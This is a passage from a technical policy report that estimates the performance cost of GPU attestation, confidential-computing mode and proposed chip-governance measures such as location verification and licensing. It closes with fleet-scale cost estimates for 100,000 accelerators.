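| Computation per step | Step time, normal (s) | Step time, confidential (s) | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10.6 | 13.5 | 21% |
| 2 seconds | 2.6 | 5.5 | 52% |

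These losses apply if communication doesn't overlap with computation. With a 10-second step, the backward pass might hide even the slower exchange, and the loss from the network could be close to zero. The loss could also be larger than estimated, because the estimate leaves out the extra encryption for the network and is based on each GPU sending and receiving at full speed simultaneously. Losses within each server would add to the total.

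Red Hat (2025) tripled training throughput on an H100 cluster not running in confidential mode by replacing virtual network cards with a faster network path. Adding RDMA to that path brought only a marginal gain for the model tested, though Red Hat considers it critical for larger models. Losing RDMA may therefore be tolerable if the remaining route is fast, but in confidential mode that route is also slow.

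Long training runs may also need restarts that don't occur in short benchmarks. According to NVIDIA's 2025 release notes, Hopper's eight-GPU mode can't replace its encryption keys while a confidential virtual machine is running. If a copy engine runs out of unused counter values for its key, the application crashes. NVIDIA advises restarting the virtual machine to get new keys, which would mean reloading the training run from a saved checkpoint. The release notes don't estimate how often a large run would need to restart.

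No published study appears to have measured confidential training across more than one server, so the slowdown for frontier-scale training is unknown. TDISP could eventually restore direct access between network cards and GPU memory. NVIDIA's 72-GPU Rubin racks could keep more of the traffic on NVLink, but a run with thousands of GPUs would still send traffic over the network between racks. A first test needs only two eight-GPU servers. It would run the same training job in normal mode, in normal mode without GPUDirect RDMA, and in confidential mode. The second run would separate the effect of losing direct access from the effect of encryption.

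## How long attestation takes and how often it must run

Published times for attesting a confidential GPU server range from about 1 to 8 seconds, excluding the time to start the machine or hash a model. A check at start-up or once a day therefore adds almost no overhead. The overhead becomes noticeable if checks stop work every minute or pause the servers of one training job at different times, or if GPUs must stop whenever the verifier is unreachable.

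### One attestation, step by step

On a server with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU, attestation goes roughly as follows.

1. The verifier supplies a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The signed evidence has to include it, so the operator can't resend an old report.
2. Software in the confidential virtual machine requests a report from the CPU. The report contains hashes of the virtual machine's firmware and later boot stages, plus 64 bytes that the software can fill with a nonce or another hash. A separate program on the host, the quoting enclave, signs this report. The signed version is called a quote.
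3. The GPU's driver passes a nonce to the GPU, which returns its own signed report.
4. The verifier checks the GPU's chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. Gu and colleagues explain that the verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It also sends several queries to NVIDIA's revocation service.
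5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values and compares them with the measurements.
6. If everything matches, a verification service can issue a signed token, which other parties can check without repeating the earlier steps.
7. A key server releases the keys that decrypt the model and data. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, in *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*, describe a design in which this happens only after both the CPU and the GPU pass.

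The verifier also has to check that the two reports come from the same machine. Otherwise, an operator could combine a CPU quote from one machine with a GPU report from another. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) demonstrates one solution on a Google Cloud machine with H100 GPUs. The virtual machine puts a hash of its web certificate in the CPU quote, and the client then requests the GPU check over a connection that uses the same certificate.

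### Three places to verify the evidence

With local verification, software in the virtual machine carries out steps 4 and 5. According to doflink's *cgpu-attest*, a toolkit for both local and remote checks, no evidence leaves the machine in local mode. The software still has to fetch reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA.

NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) does the comparison on NVIDIA's servers and returns a signed token. NVIDIA recommends this option in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. A remote party can rely on the token without trusting verification software on the operator's machine, but NVIDIA collects the IP address and unique identity of each GPU that uses the service.

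Intel (2026) offers a combined service that checks the CPU quote itself, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, and puts both results in one token. A single request can cover up to eight GPUs, with a result for each and an overall pass or fail. The combined method didn't work when CENSUS tried it on Google Cloud in April 2025, so the team ran the CPU and GPU checks separately.

### Measured times

Few good attestation timings exist. Asad and Grunseid describe the attestation chain in their Blackwell benchmark but do not time it, and nobody seems to have published an attestation time for a Blackwell GPU. The best evidence comes from two Hopper systems. Schambach and colleagues timed attestation on an H200 with an Intel CPU, and Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, timed it on an H100 with an AMD CPU.

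Three papers without GPU measurements help explain the totals. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) is about proving which data centre a virtual machine runs in. *ExclaveFL* (2024) is about training by several organisations that don't share their data, and *TPM-Attest* (2026) is about cheating in computer games.

| Study | Hardware | Runs | Operation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues | Intel TDX, one H200 | 100 | CPU and GPU attestation | 1.16 s |
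| Bodea and colleagues | AMD SEV-SNP, one H100 | 100 | Attesting the platform | 8.3 s |
| Bodea and colleagues | AMD SEV-SNP, one H100 | 100 | Attesting the model | 15.6 s |
| *Proof of Cloud* | Intel TDX, Google Cloud | 500 | CPU attestation | 0.05 s |
| *Proof of Cloud* | Intel TDX, local server | 500 | CPU attestation | 1.1 s |
| *ExclaveFL* | AMD SEV-SNP | Not stated | Fetching a signed CPU report | Under 0.007 s |
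| *TPM-Attest* | Desktop computer | 50 | Network round trip and server check | 0.70 s |

The 1.16 seconds is best read as a lower bound. Schambach and colleagues ran the verifier on the same host to avoid network delay, and they stored Intel's certificates there in advance. They also skipped any GPU measurements that the verifier didn't recognise, and they skipped one check of the CPU quote because their processor was a pre-production model.

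The CPU quote may account for most of that time, since a quote alone took 1.1 seconds on the local server in *Proof of Cloud*. The same operation was about 20 times faster on Google Cloud, and the paper tentatively attributes the difference to caching or the host's configuration.

Bodea and colleagues don't break down their 8.3 seconds. AMD's processor can sign a report in a few milliseconds, so the rest probably comes from the GPU evidence, the network, and the attestation software. The two Hopper studies differ in too many ways to show which of these takes the most time.

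Attesting a model takes longer because a computer has to hash the whole file. *ExclaveFL* reports that hashing 1 GB takes 0.687 seconds and that the time grows in proportion to file size. At that rate, a 397 GB model would take about four and a half minutes, although splitting the file among several CPU cores would shorten this. Signing takes the same time for any model because the signature covers only the short hash.

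Repeat checks can be much faster if the software keeps earlier results. In *TPM-Attest*, the first check took 15.0 seconds, of which 12.2 went to reading and hashing a log of about 8,000 entries. On later checks the software processed only new entries, which cut the log work to 0.18 seconds and the total to 2.98 seconds. Bodea and colleagues likewise reuse their platform report and make new measurements only for parts that change. Attesting a new AI agent then takes 1.6 seconds, and a user's input and output add about 0.2 seconds.

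Timings for attesting several GPUs are also missing, and Intel publishes none for its eight-GPU requests. If all of the 8.3 seconds were GPU work and software checked eight GPUs one after another, the check would take 66 seconds. Checking them in parallel could keep it near 8 seconds. A useful benchmark would time one, two, four and eight GPUs on the same server and list the network calls separately.

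### Start-up

A confidential virtual machine also takes longer to start than an ordinary one. Bodea and colleagues measured 18.1 seconds for a confidential machine and 6.5 for an ordinary one, and *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) reports 8.3 and 3.7. The extra 5–12 seconds are spent on tasks such as generating keys, encrypting the initial memory and measuring the boot process. Because preparing memory adds to the delay, a large AI server might take longer than these test machines.

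On a shared B300 server, start-up also includes setting up each customer's NVLink partition, which took Yin and Wang 10–20 seconds. An ordinary shared server may need the same step, so this time should not all be counted as overhead from confidential mode.

The longest reported delay is the roughly 20 minutes CENSUS needed to provision a machine. This included running a script to install drivers and libraries at first boot, and an operator could avoid much of the delay by preparing a disk image in advance. Loading a large model can also take minutes with unoptimised software.

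These costs matter only for short-lived machines. An extra 12 seconds is 2% of a ten-minute session but 0.002% of a week-long job.

### How often to check

Attestation usually happens once, at start-up, but Yeluri and colleagues write that it can also run periodically, depending on policy. A restart calls for a new check whatever the policy, because the GPU derives its attestation key during boot and someone has to set the GPU to "ready" again before it accepts work.

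If each check takes L seconds and stops all work, and a new one begins every T seconds, the throughput loss is L/T.

| Length of check | Once a day | Once an hour | Once a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 seconds | 0.001% | 0.03% | 1.9% |
| 5 seconds | 0.006% | 0.14% | 8.3% |
| 8.3 seconds | 0.010% | 0.23% | 13.8% |

The GPU can probably keep working during attestation, however. Its security hardware and firmware sign the report, not the cores that run the model, so kernels already running can presumably continue. The check does need some CPU time, and it might delay other requests to the GPU's control processor. NVIDIA states that attestation adds no latency to inference requests, but this refers to a check that finishes at start-up, not to checks repeated while the model is serving requests. Running an inference benchmark while attesting the GPU every ten seconds would show whether repeated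 checks slow inference.

Running attestation every minute may add little to running it every hour, unless the aim is to notice quickly when a GPU disappears. The measurements are hashes of the firmware as the GPU loaded it, so a repeat check would probably miss an attack that changed the firmware's behaviour after loading. It can show that the same GPU still responds, that it hasn't restarted with different firmware, and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked its certificate.

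### Pauses in a synchronized job

The L/T formula can badly underestimate the loss when many servers train one model together, because when one server pauses, the others soon have to wait for its results. If 1,000 servers each pause for 1 second an hour, each server's own pauses take up only 0.03% of its time. But if no two pauses overlap, the job stalls for 1,000 of every 3,600 seconds, or 28%.

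For N servers, the largest possible loss is NL/T, up to a limit of 100%. Pauses at random moments would sometimes overlap, which lowers the expected loss to

1 − (1 − L/T)^N,

or 24% in this example.

Both figures assume that the servers exchange results very often. If they exchange results only once per 10 seconds of computation, about three servers will pause during each step. Each of the three finishes one second late, so the step takes 11 seconds instead of 10, a 9% loss. A job with some slack in its schedule would lose even less.

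Pausing all the servers at the same moment avoids the problem. The job then stops for 1 second an hour, a loss of 0.03%, however many servers it uses. With eight GPUs per server, the verifier would receive evidence from 8,000 GPUs at once, but the servers wouldn't need to wait for the result. They could all collect their evidence during the pause, then resume the job while the verifier processes the evidence over the next few minutes.

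Attestation checks that run in the background don't stall the workload, provided that collecting the evidence doesn't interrupt computation. How long a check takes then affects only how soon the verifier detects a failure.

### Attestation with confidential mode off

A Blackwell GPU can sign an attestation report without running in confidential mode. NVIDIA's Corelib library requests evidence directly from the GPU's firmware, and NVIDIA says it designed and tested the library for Blackwell. The company says its newer attestation toolkit also covers "general GPU attestation" outside confidential computing. A program that only needs to verify a chip's identity and firmware could therefore avoid the throughput losses of confidential mode.

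The situation is less certain for Hopper because NVIDIA's *gpu and switch attestation* lists a confidential virtual machine as a requirement for checking an H100 or later GPU, and Corelib's stated support is for Blackwell.

A report from an ordinary server also proves less, because it doesn't show that a particular job ran on the chip that signed it. The host controls the driver, so it could pass the verifier's nonce to a different genuine GPU and return that GPU's answer. *Proof of Cloud* describes this kind of relay attack on the security chips in servers. An operator still can't make one chip pass for two, because every GPU has its own key.

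### What the reports omit

The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration. In Intel's sample token, the results for each GPU include its hardware model, a unique identifier, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is off. They don't include which program or AI model is running, how much computation the GPU has done, or who is using it.

CENSUS found that the GPU measures the firmware the driver loads but not the driver itself. The doflink toolkit lists the kernel driver among the measured components, but CENSUS's account is more plausible because the driver runs on the CPU. The verifier therefore has to check the driver through the CPU's measurements of the virtual machine. CENSUS also found that the GPU's "ready" state doesn't appear in the report, so a remote party can't use the report to confirm that setting.

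Extra software can add the workload to the evidence. Schambach and colleagues use a module in the virtual machine's operating system to hash a program as it starts and sign the result. This added only 0.015 seconds on average, but their test program did nothing except exit. The standard deviation they report, 0.15 seconds, is impossibly large for 100 timings with that average, so it may be a misprint. The hash identifies the program exactly, but this helps only if the verifier already knows what the program does. The program hash also can't distinguish between two training runs that use the same code on different data.

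The links between GPUs are another gap in attestation, because customers can't attest the B300's Fabric Manager or the switch routes it sets. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that customers can attest and having it sign the routes.

Attestation also doesn't show where the server is. *Proof of Cloud* adds a signed report from a security chip in the server, and the cloud provider can link that chip's certificate to its own data centre. The paper estimates that the combined check takes about 0.6 seconds. That fits the Google Cloud timings, but the figures for a bare-metal server add up to nearly 1.9 seconds if the steps run one after another. The method assumes that nobody has physically tampered with the server.

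### When the verifier is unavailable

Intel's combined service returns an error and no token if NVIDIA's service is slow or offline. The nonce can also expire during a long delay, and the client then has to start again. Intel advises customers to build in retries and to use an NVIDIA access key, since NVIDIA may limit requests from clients without one.

Intel can also verify the GPU evidence with a local program. This avoids the live call to NVIDIA's attestation service, but the program still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status. Storing these in advance would help during an outage, but the program could then miss a recent revocation. Reference values also need maintenance over a chip's life. In Intel's sample, the GPU's certificates last until the year 9999, but the certificates for the reference values expire in late 2027.

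Stopping every GPU whenever the verifier is unavailable could reduce output far more than the checks themselves. If the verifier were available 99.9% of the time, the fleet would lose 0.1% of its output, about 17 times as much as from a 5-second pause each day. If tokens were instead valid for 24 hours and servers renewed them hourly, only an outage of at least 23 hours would stop any work. However, a GPU whose credentials had just been revoked could keep running for up to a day.

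NVIDIA says its service can handle data centres with thousands of GPUs without slowing down, but gives no response times with that claim.

A machine that has not been tampered with can still fail attestation. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known issue in which GPU attestation may report a mismatch in one measurement record, and says that Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix. Shutting down automatically after one failed check would waste computing time when such a bug occurs, so it would be sensible to retry and use a second form of verification before stopping a large job.

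## What governance proposals would keep switched on

The chip rules closest to adoption in late 2026 would require checks on where AI chips are and whether they are genuine. Neither check requires confidential mode, so most of the benchmarked throughput losses don't apply. The losses matter more for ambitious proposals, in which hardware would encrypt a chip's links, record its work, or stop it from running without permission.

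### From policy reports to a bill in Congress

Two reports from January 2024 set out many of the ideas. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, Aarne, Fist and Withers of the Center for a New American Security argued that leading AI chips already had much of the functionality needed to enforce rules on their use. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* examined two designs. With offline licensing, a chip needs a renewable digital licence to keep working. With a fixed set, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a chosen group of other chips, so an owner can't combine many small systems into a supercomputer.

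*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more general design, called flexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a separate "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and the outside world. This processor could encrypt and sign the chip's communications and, optionally, enforce rules on what the chip does. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives examples of such rules, including limits on computation and training dataset size. It calls flexHEGs conceptual and recommends working on offline licensing and fixed sets in parallel, partly to reduce risk sooner.

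The US Chip Security Act is much narrower. It would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are, with the aim of stopping smuggling. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the vote to an indictment the week before, in which prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers.

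By early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip export bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach three bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the defence bill. Congress had not yet voted on the combined package.

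Complying with the Act might not require running anything on a GPU. Faisal writes that the Commerce Department would have to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced chips shipped abroad. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), an earlier draft gave three options: facility inspections, company attestations, or location signals from the chips. Inspecting a data centre by reading serial numbers wouldn't slow down any model. A "company attestation" is presumably a statement by the company, not a cryptographic report from the hardware.

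PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises a version of the bill with a second stage, in which the Commerce Department has a year to study additional mechanisms, including tamper prevention and workload verification, along with their costs and vulnerabilities. The department could then require some of them within two years. The benchmarks would be most useful when the department is determining those costs.

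### Which measured costs apply

The table matches each proposed feature with the closest available measurement. An always-on governance feature is any check or restriction that stays enabled for as long as a chip is in use, even if it runs only briefly each day.

| Feature | Needs confidential mode? | Closest measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation at start-up | Not on Blackwell | About 1–8 seconds per start |
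| Recurring attestation | Not on Blackwell | The same time per check |
| Location check by signal delay | No | None published |
| Periodic licence | No | None published; probably similar to attestation |
| Signed record of workloads | Depends on who makes the record | Hashing at 0.7 seconds per GB on a CPU |
| Encrypted or restricted links | Not necessarily | On Blackwell, 10–15 µs per exchange and 11–18% of bandwidth |
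| Mandatory confidential mode | Yes | Throughput losses of about 0–59% in inference and 10–32% in training |

The range in the last row is so wide that policymakers requiring confidential mode would need to consider the software as well as the chip. Smaller companies could lose the most performance because they have fewer engineers to tune their software.

### Attestation in NVIDIA's compliance tool

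NVIDIA already offers recurring attestation in Fleet Intelligence, a data-centre monitoring service that covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The company originally presented the service as optional, but on November 30, 2026, it announced that it would make the service mandatory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls.

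The owner installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to NVIDIA's technical description of the service, the agent reads the machine's state without changing its configuration. It sends health data to NVIDIA's cloud. It also obtains signed evidence from the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation service checks that evidence daily or on demand. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what else the agent collects, including the server's public IP address, the serial number of each GPU, and firmware versions.

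NVIDIA states in the installation guide that attestation in Fleet Intelligence, its compliance tool, "applies to non-CC mode systems". The tool therefore attests GPUs with confidential mode off, which avoids the slow copies, slow launches and encrypted links in the benchmarks.

NVIDIA calls the agent "low-footprint" but gives no overhead figure in its description. The attestation itself should add very little overhead. The *Confidential compute attestation guide* from the cloud provider io.net gives 30–60 seconds as the normal time for a check, much longer than the published Hopper measurements. Even if the GPU did no work for a full minute every day, it would lose only 0.07% of its output. Continuous health monitoring could add more overhead, because it uses some CPU time all day. Running the same inference benchmark with and without the agent would measure the agent's effect on performance.

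Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper GPUs but can't attest them, and according to NVIDIA's other documentation, attesting an H100 requires a confidential virtual machine. But a regulator that wanted signed evidence from Hopper GPUs wouldn't necessarily have to make owners keep confidential mode on. Owners could restart each server in that mode for an occasional check and then switch back. If this took ten minutes a month, the server would lose about 0.02% of its running time, whereas many workloads lose 5–40% of their performance if they stay in confidential mode. The server would need a suitable CPU, and the check would show only what was true on that day.

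### Locating a chip by signal delay

A location check by signal delay, often called a ping, measures how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the answer arrives after t seconds over fibre, the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

d ≤ 200,000 × t / 2 km.

A round trip of 1 millisecond places the chip within 100 km of the server. Measurements from several servers can narrow the area further. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer, because the signal can't travel any faster.

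Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports the estimate secondhand, from another news site. That accuracy is enough to identify a country in most cases, but not a building. A signal takes about 0.32 milliseconds to travel 32 km and back, so the chip has to answer very quickly.

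Existing attestation is far too slow for locating a chip. A check that takes 1.16 seconds, the fastest published time for a CPU and GPU together, would only show that the chip is within 116,000 km, which covers the whole Earth. Even the 7 milliseconds that an AMD processor needs to sign a report would add as much as 700 km of uncertainty. A better method would first use attestation to agree on a secret key with the chip, and then time a very short reply that uses the key. Attestation would then run only rarely, and the timed replies would add almost no overhead.

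This method works only if the key stays inside the chip. If a program on the host holds the key, the owner could copy the key to a computer in a permitted country and have that computer answer in the chip's place. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence infers location from server telemetry and communications latency. NVIDIA's documentation describes an agent that runs on the owner's machine, and an owner can disguise a public IP address with a relay. The tool is probably good at detecting when a chip disappears from an honest customer's inventory, but it is likely to be weaker against a customer who helps with the smuggling.

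### Licences and the cost of a failed renewal

Bill Foster, a House Democrat who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter bill for 2027. Newsroom America reports that the bill would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, and that the licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect.

Checking a licence means verifying a signature and an expiry date, which should take no longer than attestation. The chip can do this at start-up or in the background, so it should barely affect normal throughput. Failed renewals would waste more computing time. Suppose each server has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to renew, because of a network fault or an administrative error. A training job on 1,000 servers then has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of losing at least one server at each renewal, and the whole job may have to stop until a spare takes over.

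Allowing early renewal would avoid most of these stoppages, but it has the same trade-off as long-lived attestation tokens. If a licence lasts 30 days and an operator can renew it at any time in the last week, a fault of a few hours does no harm, but a banned user could keep computing for up to a month. A licence that the government could cancel within minutes would be more useful in an emergency but need a much more reliable verification service.

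### Recording what a chip has done

Because a location check doesn't show what a chip is computing, proposals to limit large training runs need a record of the work, such as a count of operations or signed hashes of the model at different points in training.

Hashing a model occasionally takes fairly little time. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 140 GB, and one CPU core would need about 96 seconds to hash it at the speed *ExclaveFL* reports. The GPU could continue training in the meantime. Copying the model to the CPU through a single context in confidential mode would take 12 seconds. If the job stopped for this copy once an hour, it would lose 0.3% of its time. Training software already saves checkpoints, so the record might need no extra copy.

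The party being checked owns the CPU and could hash a different file. To make the record trustworthy, either a confidential virtual machine or a separate processor has to produce it. A confidential virtual machine brings back the overhead of confidential mode, at least on the CPU, while a separate processor requires new hardware.

Continuous supervision could slow an AI chip much more than keeping occasional records would. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a flexHEG processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The AI chip doesn't have to wait if this processor only observes, but it does if the processor must approve each command first. Asad and Grunseid's test program launched 181 kernels in a normal step of 2.64 milliseconds, so a 1-microsecond check before each launch would lengthen the step by about 7%. Approving a whole CUDA graph at once would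 lengthen it by only a few hundredths of a percent. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a rule-enforcing processor should check large units of work.

### Encrypting or restricting links

The performance of a flexHEG would depend heavily on where its boundary lies. If each GPU had its own enclosure and guarantee processor, all NVLink traffic would leave the enclosure and need encryption. A B200's NVLink can carry 900 GB/s in each direction. The CPU core in the H100 study by Yang and colleagues encrypted 3.36 GB/s, so matching that rate would take about 270 such cores per direction for every GPU. A small general-purpose processor couldn't do this alone. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) therefore includes dedicated cryptography hardware among its design options.

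Such hardware can work at high speed, as it does in Blackwell, although the GPUs still lose some bandwidth and the switches can no longer add numbers in transit. A retrofit for chips without this hardware could be far slower, as in the emulation by Lee and colleagues.

The flexHEG overview also allows several AI chips to share one enclosure and one guarantee processor, which could avoid most of the NVLink slowdown. With eight GPUs and their switches in the same enclosure, data between them would never leave it, so NVLink could stay unencrypted and multicast could keep working. Only network traffic to other servers would need encryption, and Petrie and Aarne consider repurposing the network card as the guarantee processor. The disadvantage is that a technician would have to open or replace the whole enclosure when one GPU failed.

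A fixed set of chips might not need continuous encryption either. The chips could authenticate one another when they connect and refuse high-speed links to chips outside the set. An owner with physical access might then splice another device into a link after the initial check, and preventing that would require authenticating every message. Authentication doesn't encrypt the data, so a trusted switch could still add the numbers passing through it. Some delay might remain, as on the H200, where confidential mode slows exchanges between GPUs even though it doesn't encrypt NVLink.

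A fixed set is meant to prevent some large jobs, but its main drawback is that it also makes legitimate changes harder. A data centre that merges two clusters or replaces a broken GPU would need approval for the new arrangement. An on/off benchmark can't measure this drawback.

### Protection from the owner

Confidential computing and chip governance guard against different adversaries. In the benchmarks, a customer rents a machine and wants to hide data from the company that runs it. In governance, a government or treaty partner wants reliable facts about a chip whose owner may want to deceive them. The chip's owner may also be the customer, in which case it chooses all the software in the confidential virtual machine.

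Some of the protections that slow the chip are unnecessary for this second purpose. A regulator who wants to know that a chip is genuine and located in Malaysia doesn't need to encrypt the prompts the CPU sends to it. Such checks reduce throughput far less than confidential mode does.

Confidential mode can make oversight harder because it prevents a cloud provider from looking inside a customer's virtual machine, and the provider may be the party best placed to notice a prohibited training run. To avoid shielding the companies it was meant to check, a rule that made the mode mandatory would also need a way to attest the workload, for example by including an approved program's hash in the attestation evidence.

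In other ways, governance needs stronger protection than the benchmarks cover. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package, and a chip's owner has years to try. Researchers have repeatedly shown that attackers with physical access to a server can defeat protections that hold against remote ones. The flexHEG enclosure is a response to this. A sealed box wouldn't necessarily slow computation, but it would cost money to design, build, cool and inspect. Throughput benchmarks don't include those costs, so a small measured slowdown doesn't show that enforcing governance against a determined owner would be cheap.

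### The dispute over feasibility and security

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say verification needs little new technology. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that exporters could use either purpose-built hardware or software that runs on existing chips. It also describes a letter in which companies backed the bill and rejected the claim that it would hurt American sales abroad. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* argues that location checks would allow more exports, because BIS could approve sales to countries it would otherwise consider too risky. On this view, the added exports could outweigh a small ongoing overhead.

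The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. That account is weak evidence on its own because NVIDIA put nothing in writing, and because the Newsroom America article that reports it also says Jensen Huang had resigned, although NVIDIA's later announcement names him as chief executive.

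NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that some form of tracking is practical. A Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the wider compliance programme as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. But a tool that works for cooperative customers may not catch smugglers. Voltgrid News also points out that NVIDIA hasn't said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what happens to a company that refuses.

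Security is the more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that adding location verification would give attackers new ways to compromise the systems that use these chips. NVIDIA has long made a related argument, and when it introduced its monitoring software, it stressed that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

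This objection applies much more strongly to Foster's planned licences than to a location report, because a flaw in a licensing system could stop the chips. Someone who stole the licensing key or took over the renewal service might disable thousands of servers at once. A flaw in a program that only reads data could still expose the locations and serial numbers of a company's chips, or give an attacker a foothold on the server.

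The Center for AI Safety replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes only bars interpreting the Act as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. A chipmaker could still add such a feature voluntarily.

The same clause could make performance measurements legally important. A daily attestation that reduces output by less than 0.1% would hardly count as hindering a chip, but a mandatory confidential mode that reduces it by 20% or 30% on common software might. If the clause remains in the final law, a chipmaker that opposes the mode could cite benchmarks of stock software, and the Commerce Department could respond with benchmarks of patched software.

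## Worked estimates for a fleet of 100,000 accelerators

An operator that loses throughput to a governance feature can make up for it with more GPUs. Suppose it has 100,000 of them, in 12,500 servers of eight, and all are busy. If the feature removes a share t of normal output, restoring that output takes

extra GPUs = 100,000 × t / (1 − t).

With a 3% loss, each GPU does 0.97 of its former work, so the operator needs 100,000 / 0.97 = 103,093 GPUs, or 3,093 more. For a measured slowdown factor s, the operator needs 100,000 × (s − 1) more GPUs.

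### The price of a GPU for a year

Rental prices are a convenient way to convert GPUs to money, because they normally cover the chip's share of the server, the building and the electricity. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives these median posted prices for early November 2026:

| GPU | On demand, per hour | Reserved, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | $9.32 | $5.02 |
| B200 | $7.99 | Not stated |
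| H200 | $4.61 | Not stated |
| H100 | $3.92 | $3.26 |

The estimates below use the median reserved price for a B300, because an operator of this size would probably sign long contracts. That price comes to $43,975 per GPU over the 8,760 hours of a year, or about $4.4 billion for the fleet. At the on-demand price, every cost would be 1.86 times as high. A very large customer might pay less than the reserved median, since the index leaves out privately negotiated contracts.

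### Attestation alone

If a check stops each GPU for 5 seconds once a day, the GPU works for 86,395 of the day's 86,400 seconds. To make up the lost time, the operator needs 100,000 × 5 / 86,395 = 5.8 extra GPUs, which cost about $254,000 a year. The two published check times for Hopper, 1.16 and 8.3 seconds, would require 1.3 and 9.6 extra GPUs respectively. A one-minute check would require only about 70.

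The cost of attestation rises quickly as checks become more frequent. If each check pauses every GPU for 5 seconds, hourly checks require 139 extra GPUs to make up for the lost time, at a cost of $6.1 million a year. Checks every minute require 9,091 extra GPUs, at $400 million a year. That is more GPUs than the fleet would need to offset the slowdown from confidential mode at the worst load in NVIDIA's inference benchmark.

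These figures assume that the servers work independently. If one training job used all 12,500 servers and they exchanged results almost constantly, daily 5-second pauses at random times would stall it for 1 − (1 − 5/86,400)^12,500 = 51% of the time. If the servers exchanged results once per 10 seconds of computation, the loss would be roughly 28%. Pausing every server at the same moment would bring the loss back to the equivalent of 5.8 GPUs.

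### Confidential mode for all inference

The range of losses for tuned software is 1.5% (measured by Asad and Grunseid on four B200s) to 7.5% (at the worst load in NVIDIA's benchmark). For stock software, the range is 25% (the low end of Verma and Drean's planning figure for busy Blackwell servers) to 39% (Asad and Grunseid's worst SGLang result).

| Software | Throughput loss | Extra GPUs | Cost per year |
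|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, model on four GPUs | 1.5% | 1,523 | $67 million |
| Tuned, model on eight GPUs | 3% | 3,093 | $136 million |
| Tuned, worst load | 7.5% | 8,108 | $357 million |
| Stock vLLM, busy server | 25% | 33,333 | $1.47 billion |
| Stock SGLang, worst load | 39% | 63,934 | $2.81 billion |

The number of extra GPUs needed to offset a performance loss grows faster than the loss, because the added GPUs also run in confidential mode. A 39% loss is 13 times as large as a 3% loss but takes 21 times as many extra GPUs to offset.

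A few badly configured servers can account for most of the extra capacity a fleet needs. Suppose 90,000 GPUs run tuned software and lose 3% of their performance, while the other 10,000 lose 39%. To make up the loss, the operator needs 2,784 extra GPUs for the first group and 6,393 for the second, so a tenth of the fleet accounts for 70% of the extra capacity.

The benchmark studies don't report what the tuning costs, but the savings limit how much is worth spending on it. Cutting the loss from 25% to 3% would save this operator 30,240 GPUs, or $1.33 billion a year, which would pay for a very large engineering team. For a company with a single eight-GPU server, the same improvement is worth about $106,000 a year at the same rental price, so it would do better to wait for another organization to release a patch.

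### Confidential mode for all training

The first three jobs in the table below are Asad and Grunseid's runs on B200s, and the two fine-tuning jobs are Verma and Drean's on H200s. The costs are again calculated at the B300 price so that the rows are comparable.

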